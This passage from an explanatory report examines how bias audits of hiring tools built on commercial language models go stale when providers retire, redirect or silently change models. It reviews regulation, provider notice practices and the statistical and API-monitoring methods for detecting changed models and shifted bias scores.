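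The Act sets one calendar limit. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. When a vendor assesses its own hiring system, there is no certificate, so the assessment has no expiry date.

None of this binds vendors of hiring software yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them through a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply generally come under them only after a significant change in design, so replacing the model could bring an old hiring tool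 under the Act.

Testing for racial bias often requires data on race, which EU privacy law protects strictly. One amendment listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) may make re-audits easier by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### Other rules that respond to a change

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to assess the danger before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. They must review the assessment where necessary, at least when the risk changes. Discrimination is one of the risks they have to consider, but the regulation doesn't require any particular bias test.

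Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. Replacing a model with a new one that does the same job might not count as either kind of change.

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, called for an impact assessment every year and another within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start, so it is more useful as an example of how to draft such a rule than as evidence of how one works.

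### What providers promise

All these rules put the duty on whoever sells or uses the system, but the company behind the model decides when to change it. Facchini therefore coded 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contracts of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosts other companies' models. One person coded the passages with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better contracts than the public ones. But readers can check most of the main entries against the firms' own pages.

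The table compares the minimum notice for generally available models with the notice that customers received.

| Firm | Stated minimum | Model | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 | 3 months |
| | | GPT-5 | 6 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large, 2024 version | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 103 days |
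| | | Gemini 4 Argon | 14 days |
| | | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None in the changelog |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not documented |

Facchini found that providers gave less than the stated minimum notice of a model's shutdown in both cases that could be checked, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large. OpenAI confirms that it announced GPT-4.1's shutdown on 14 October 2026 and set it for 14 January 2027. Its policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason for the short notice on GPT-4.1.

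Two cases are too few to show that providers generally break their promises. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists five rounds of retirements for 2026, all with 60 to 62 days' notice.

A provider can also shorten the notice it promises. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page, whose latest entry is from September 2024, promised at least six months' notice and a year of guaranteed availability. It listed the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet as available until at least June 2025. Anthropic kept the model running past that date, but announced its retirement only 76 days in advance. A customer who had planned a re-audit around six months' notice would have had less than half that time.

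Google made no such promise for its stable models. On 18 September 2026, it wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated two of them 45 days later. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash is one of the 14 models in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, so anyone who repeats the audit with that model name now tests Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead.

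For an auditor, such a redirect is worse than a shutdown. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail and the customer has to notice, whereas the hiring tool keeps working after a redirect. Some hosts redirect requests to help their customers. According to Databricks' *Retired models policy*, if a model's developer gives less notice than Databricks has promised, Databricks tries to make up the difference by temporarily sending requests to a similar version. The customer gets the full transition period, but with a model that nobody has audited for that use.

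The host can also affect how long a model stays available. Microsoft lists 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1 on Azure, three months before OpenAI's date.

### What contracts and model names guarantee

None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes to it. Google reserves the right to discontinue any interface at any time without liability. OpenAI lets customers leave if the company materially reduces a service's functionality, but this doesn't keep an audited model running. Anthropic's 60-day notice period is in its documentation, not its commercial terms.

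Pinned model names offer some protection against model changes. Four of the six firms have them, and four offer general names that move to newer models over time. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that these general names can expose customers to "silent updates" and recommends pinning a version. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a pinned name will stay the same, but this promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the answers of an unchanged model.

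When a change in safety policy or hidden instructions noticeably affects a model's answers, Together AI does not redirect customers automatically. It announces a new model and keeps both the old and new ones available for two weeks. An auditor who is ready in time can test both on the same day and compare them directly.

### Two audits and three models

Given Google's shutdown dates, an audit can remain legally current after the model it covered is gone. Suppose a New York employer uses a screening tool built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and has it audited on 14 September 2025, the day Facchini tested the same model. When Google shuts the model down, the vendor moves the tool to Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the two replacements Google recommends.

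| Date | Event | Audit under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Sep 2025 | Auditor tests the tool with Gemini 2.0 Flash | First audit begins its year |
| 18 Feb 2026 | Google announces the shutdown | 208 days left |
| 1 Jun 2026 | Google shuts down the model, and the vendor switches to Gemini 3.5 Flash | 105 days left |
| 14 Sep 2026 | Auditor tests the tool again | Second audit begins its year |
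| 8 Oct 2026 | Google redirects requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash | 341 days left |

The employer complies throughout, unless the vendor's switch legally creates a new tool. But for 105 days, a model the auditor never tested screens the applicants. The employer pays for a second audit on time, and 24 days later Google replaces the model again. This time nothing stops working, so the employer and the vendor may not notice.

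The second audit could be out of date even before the redirect. If it uses all the tool's decisions since the first audit, and applications arrived at a steady rate, 71% of those decisions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. If bias got worse in June, the older decisions would dilute the change.

More notice wouldn't necessarily have helped. Google announced the shutdown 103 days ahead but didn't release Gemini 3.5 Flash until 19 May, so the vendor had both models available for 13 days.

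### Yearly audits or audits after each change

A yearly audit is easy to plan and enforce because the employer knows when to hire an auditor and an inspector needs only to compare two dates. It also works without the model provider's cooperation and will eventually cover a change that nobody announced. But if a model changes at a random point in the year, the next audit is six months away on average.

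That delay matters because many models last about a year. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* notes that the company has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. With 60 days' notice before retirement, such a model is available for about 14 months. If the auditor tests it after the first two months, the yearly audit will still stand when the model is retired.

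Facchini argues that changes to a model should trigger re-audits. Organizations would have reason to test again after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the technical identifier returned with an answer. Providers would have to announce such events and state in every response which model produced it. This would focus testing on the results most likely to be out of date, and an organization that runs an unchanged model on its own computers would not have to repeat the audit every year.

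The cost is harder to predict. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026, so a company that always used the newest version would have needed four audits in under four months. At 500 tokens per prompt and 1,000 per answer, the 5,400 requests in one run of Facchini's test would cost about $90 on Gemini 4 Neon at the December 2026 price, but an independent auditor costs far more. The audit New York requires also can't measure a new model's real decisions until the model has made enough of them, while a paired audit can run on or before the day of the change.

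Someone also has to decide which changes to a model require a new audit. Requiring a full audit for every new safety filter may lead companies to avoid useful updates. But if only substantial changes require one, the vendor usually judges first whether an audit is necessary, and the vendor would have to pay for it.

A rule that requires a new audit when a model changes fails if nobody announces the change. The results for GPT-4.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 shifted while the models' names stayed the same, and Facchini found no documented change that would explain this. A yearly deadline is worth keeping alongside such rules because it limits how long an unannounced change can go unexamined. A small automated test every week or month would shorten that time further, and a clear shift in its results could trigger a full audit.

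### Auditing several models at once

Facchini also proposes auditing a whole class of models, such as a provider's successive releases, reasoning that a bias they share will persist in the next model. An organization that knew how consistently models favored elite universities and women in the investment test could have expected the next model to do the same and taken precautions in advance.

But racial gaps in hiring are less consistent than the elite premium. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the race gap changed direction after GPT-3.5-turbo, so an auditor who tested that model in 2023 and assumed the direction would persist would have been wrong about the next one. The elite premium kept the same direction, but its size changed, which matters in New York because employers there have to publish a number.

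Testing several models is therefore more useful for learning which biases to look for than for clearing a model that doesn't exist yet. It helps most when the likely successors are already available. OpenAI names GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, so a company that still uses the older model can run the same paired audit on both until 14 January 2027 and compare the results before deciding whether to switch.

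## How to test whether a bias score has changed

To find out whether a bias score has changed, a tester should give the old and new models the same items and count how many results switched in each direction. For most types of bias, the standard collections contain too few pairs to detect a five-point shift this way, and failing to detect a change doesn't show that the score is stable. Between full audits, cheap automated checks can reveal that a provider has changed a model, but not whether the change affected its bias.

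### Repeating the audit

A fair comparison depends mostly on what the tester saved the first time and decided in advance:

1. Save the exact prompts, settings and individual answers from the first audit. The overall score isn't enough, because the tester has to match each old answer with the new answer to the same item.
2. If the old model is still available, run both models on the same day, with the requests in random order.
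3. Record the model name that the provider returns with every answer.
4. Run the test more than once on the same model, including a repeat a few weeks later, to see how much the score varies anyway.
5. Calculate a separate score for each type of bias.
6. Choose the statistical test, the list of comparisons and the largest tolerable change before looking at the new results.

Deleting even a few unusable answers can skew a bias score. In Facchini's investment test, only 251 of 248,400 answers broke the required format, but in one model's run they were concentrated in certain groups of founders and certain hours. Deleting them would have mostly removed answers about minority founders and founders from less prestigious universities, so Facchini recovered every answer with one fixed rule.

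Facchini repeated the GPT-4.1 test after five weeks, which gave a baseline for judging the change over the preceding year. The premium for elite universities had changed ten times as much over that year as in those five weeks, and the premium for French names four times as much. For women and for Latino names, the two changes were about the same size, so the yearly change could be ordinary variation. These ratios are rough because they rest on a single repeat.

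### McNemar's test

Pairs that give the same result under both models don't affect the change in score. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs that switched:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs that switched towards the stereotype and c the number that switched away from it. If pairs are equally likely to switch in either direction, b and c should be about equal. The larger the statistic, the harder it is to explain the imbalance by chance. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level.

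Suppose a developer updates a model and retests it on the 60 disability pairs in CrowS-Pairs. Seven pairs switch towards the stereotype and three away from it, a net change of four pairs that raises the score by 6.7 points. McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is (4 − 1)² / 10 = 0.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.34. An imbalance at least this large would occur about one time in three if switches in both directions were equally likely.

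Of the 516 race pairs, 70 switch towards the stereotype and 39 switch away from it. The score rises by 6.0 points, and the statistic is (31 − 1)² / 109 = 8.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. This smaller rise is much stronger evidence of a change because it involves 109 switches instead of ten.

Matching the answers also makes the test more sensitive. If the race score rose from 40 to 46 and the tester had kept only those two percentages, a test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.05.

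Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a single hiring model favored one group. To compare the gaps of two models instead, a tester can score each pair of applicants under each model as 1 if only the White-coded candidate got a "yes", −1 if only the Black-coded one did, and 0 otherwise. The average of the new score minus the old score, times 100, is the change in the gap in percentage points.

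McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true when several share a job posting. Gao and colleagues used four pairs of applicants for each posting, so they drew whole postings at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The same method works for the change between two models.

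### How many pairs a re-audit needs

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the shift and on how many pairs switch in total:

N = (1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²))² / d²

Here, s is the fraction of pairs that switch in either direction, and d is the net shift, also as a fraction. The constants give a test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If a fifth of the pairs switch and the score moves by five percentage points, N is about 625, with about 78 pairs switching one way and 47 the other. Subtracting 1 in McNemar's formula makes the test slightly stricter and raises N to about 665.

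The table shows the smallest shift that each category could detect with 80% probability if a fifth of its pairs switched.

| Category | Pairs | Detectable shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, disability | 60 | 15.9 |
| StereoSet, religion | 79 | 13.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 105 | 12.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 262 | 7.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race or colour | 516 | 5.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,508 | 3.2 |

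Under this assumption, 79 pairs are too few to reliably detect even the 12-point rise in the Twitter models' religion score on StereoSet. If only a tenth of the pairs switched, detecting a five-point shift would take about 310 pairs, so it helps to do a trial run to estimate the share that switch. Asking the same 60 questions ten times is not equivalent to testing 600 pairs.

### Testing many types of bias

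A tester who checks nine unrelated types of bias at the 5% level has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so its corrected threshold was 0.0036. At that threshold, the race gaps for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041) were no longer significant.

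Facchini used the Holm correction, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The tester has to fix the list of tests in advance because the number of tests can determine whether a result is significant. The race example's p-value of 0.004 is significant after correction for the nine types in CrowS-Pairs, where the threshold is 0.0056. If the tester adds the four StereoSet types, the threshold falls to 0.0038 and the result is no longer significant. Correction also increases the number of pairs needed to detect the five-point shift, from 625 per type to about 1,040 at the threshold for nine types.

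### Variation between training runs

A significant McNemar result means that the two models compared probably differ on stereotypes like those tested. It can't show that newer training text caused the difference, because retraining on the old text with another random seed might have changed the score just as much.

Suppose the race score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of three points. The difference between one old and one new model would then have a standard deviation of 4.2 points by chance, so a six-point rise wouldn't be unusual, even though its p-value on the pairs is 0.004. With five models trained on each text, the standard deviation of the difference between the two average scores would fall to 1.9 points.

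Sellam and colleagues developed a test for such changes, the Multi-Bootstrap, along with their 25 copies of BERT. It repeatedly draws both models and test items at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference in scores each time. They used it to compare existing models that were further pretrained on text with randomly swapped pronouns against models trained on such text from scratch. The models trained from scratch had a lower gender bias score, at 0.19 against 0.26.

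The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when Sellam and colleagues drew only the models at random, 0.053 when they drew only the occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they drew both, so the result was less certain than it first appeared. If each new model continues from an old one, the method keeps the two together in every draw, which removes much of the noise.

When only one copy of the old model exists, as is often the case, Sellam and colleagues recommend training several copies of the new one, calculating a confidence interval for their average score, and reporting where the old score falls relative to that interval. They still advise caution, because nobody knows how much the old model's score would have varied across copies.

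Customers can't retrain a commercial model, but they can run the test repeatedly to see how much its answers vary. This is enough to judge whether an old audit still describes the model in use. Attributing a change in the score to newer training text requires several training runs.

### Showing that a score has stayed the same

The disability example had a p-value of 0.34, but the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from −1.9 to +15.2 points. The test therefore can't exclude a large increase in bias, so an employer couldn't use it to show that the update made no difference.

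An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that a score is stable. The tester sets a margin, the largest acceptable change, and assumes the real change is at least that large until the data show otherwise. The tester can claim stability if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin. The disability result doesn't meet this condition with a margin of five points, so the tester can't claim that score is stable.

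A change can also be statistically significant but small enough to accept. If 170 of the 1,508 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs switched towards the stereotype and 130 switched away from it, the overall score would rise by 2.7 points, with a p-value of about 0.02. The 90% interval would be 0.8 to 4.5 points, entirely within the five-point margin.

Showing that a score is stable takes slightly more data than detecting a change. If a fifth of the pairs switch and the true change is zero, a tester needs about 685 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the score stayed within a margin of five points. A three-point margin would require about 1,900 pairs, more than CrowS-Pairs contains. With 60 pairs, the margin would have to be about 17 points.

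Facchini ran equivalence tests on the changes in GPT-4.1's nine effects. None of the changes was significant when analyzed by founder name, but only five could be shown to be smaller than 0.20 standard deviations. The other four were the changes for French, Han Chinese and Kurdish names and for Chinese universities. With a margin of 0.10, none of the nine passed. Facchini hadn't set these margins in advance, which weakens even the five positive results.

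### Who sets the margin

An independent auditor or a regulator should set the margin before anyone tests the new model. Otherwise, a tester who has already seen a four-point change can pick a margin of five points so that the change falls within it. The company that sells the system also has a reason to prefer a wide margin, since exceeding it may mean paying for a new audit.

The margin can be based on how much a model's behavior varies for harmless reasons. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. When testing for toxic language, they tolerated as much change as they got from giving the same model different sampling settings. When testing translation, they tolerated as much as they got from adding examples to the prompt. They suggest that a developer watching for side effects could accept more change than a regulator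 checking a certified model, and that the regulator might accept none.

But ordinary variation can be harmful. If changing the sampling settings moves a hiring gap by three points, that shift counts as normal under a three-point margin. When a model is used for decisions about people, it is better to base the margin on how many of them a change would affect. For a tool that screens 20,000 Black applicants a year, a one-percentage-point fall in their callback rate means 200 fewer callbacks. A regulator can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing anything about the model, then require enough test items to detect a fall of that size.

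### Monitoring without repeated false alarms

A company that runs an ordinary test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Richter and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test, which lets the tester check the results after every batch and stop at any time.

The test resembles a series of bets. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1. A small neural network trained on the earlier batches then bets on how the scores will differ, starting with a stake of 1. After each prompt, the stake changes as follows:

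new stake = old stake × (1 + f(old model's score) − f(new model's score)) / e^ε

Here f is the network's output and ε is the tolerated difference. If the real difference is within ε, the stake has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs, so a stake of 20 counts as a detected change.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in small steps and tested whether their answers had become more toxic. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the smallest changes to Llama 3, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. When they replaced Llama 3 with a much better translation model, the test detected the change in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

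The study didn't test social bias, which would probably take more prompts because a paired audit would need one score for each pair of applicants, and most pairs show no sign of bias. In the hiring audit, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. The test also isn't designed to find isolated changes that ordinary prompts rarely trigger. A company that no longer has access to the old model would need a large store of that model's answers to run the test.

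### Checking whether the model has changed

Checking whether a provider is still serving the same model takes much less work than measuring the model's bias again. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared ten answers to each of 25 prompts with answers from a reference model. Their test measures how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match each other more than they match answers from the other source, the models probably differ.

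In simulations, the test had a median probability of 77% of detecting changes such as compressing or watermarking a model. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a similar test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The test compares that answer with about 100 answers from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer. It therefore works for models with public weights, but not for GPT or Claude.

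Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, and these give far more information than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and tracked the average logarithms of these probabilities over time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. One request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin on the same basis.

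The researchers monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

A newer method needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model reverses which is more likely. The same happens with closely matched stereotype pairs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), five such prompts with three answers each were enough for good accuracy, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The nearest text-only competitor cost $67 a year.

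The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 services they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model, which its changelog confirmed.

None of these tests measures bias. One step of fine-tuning would trigger them but may not change a hiring gap. A new safety filter that responds only to questions about race might not affect the reply to "x", so a test that relies on that reply could miss it. A detected change is therefore a good reason to run a paired audit, but failing to detect one isn't a reason to skip the next audit.

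### Fairness drift in hospital models

Medicine has a longer record of monitoring deployed models, although most of them are much simpler than language models. Davis, Dorn and colleagues call a change in a model's fairness over time "fairness drift". In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), they studied it in 1.74 million operations on American veterans. They trained random forest models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then compared the models' performance by race and sex for each quarter until 2023.

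The researchers evaluated the original models alongside versions that they adjusted whenever predictions became less accurate for patients overall. Fairness changed over time in both sets of models. Updates sometimes closed a gap that had opened between groups and sometimes widened it. Updating affected overall accuracy more than it affected the gaps, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy could have missed a growing difference between groups.

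Even with this much data, the estimates for women, who made up about 9% of the cases, had wide confidence intervals. Davis and colleagues also tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a significance threshold of 1% instead of 5% to limit false alarms. Their results are therefore better evidence that fairness can drift than of how often it does.

Davis and colleagues kept the original models running alongside the updated ones and compared the two on the same patients. Any difference between them had to come from the updates, while changes in both could come from the patients or their care. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can do the same by keeping the old version and running every new audit on both.
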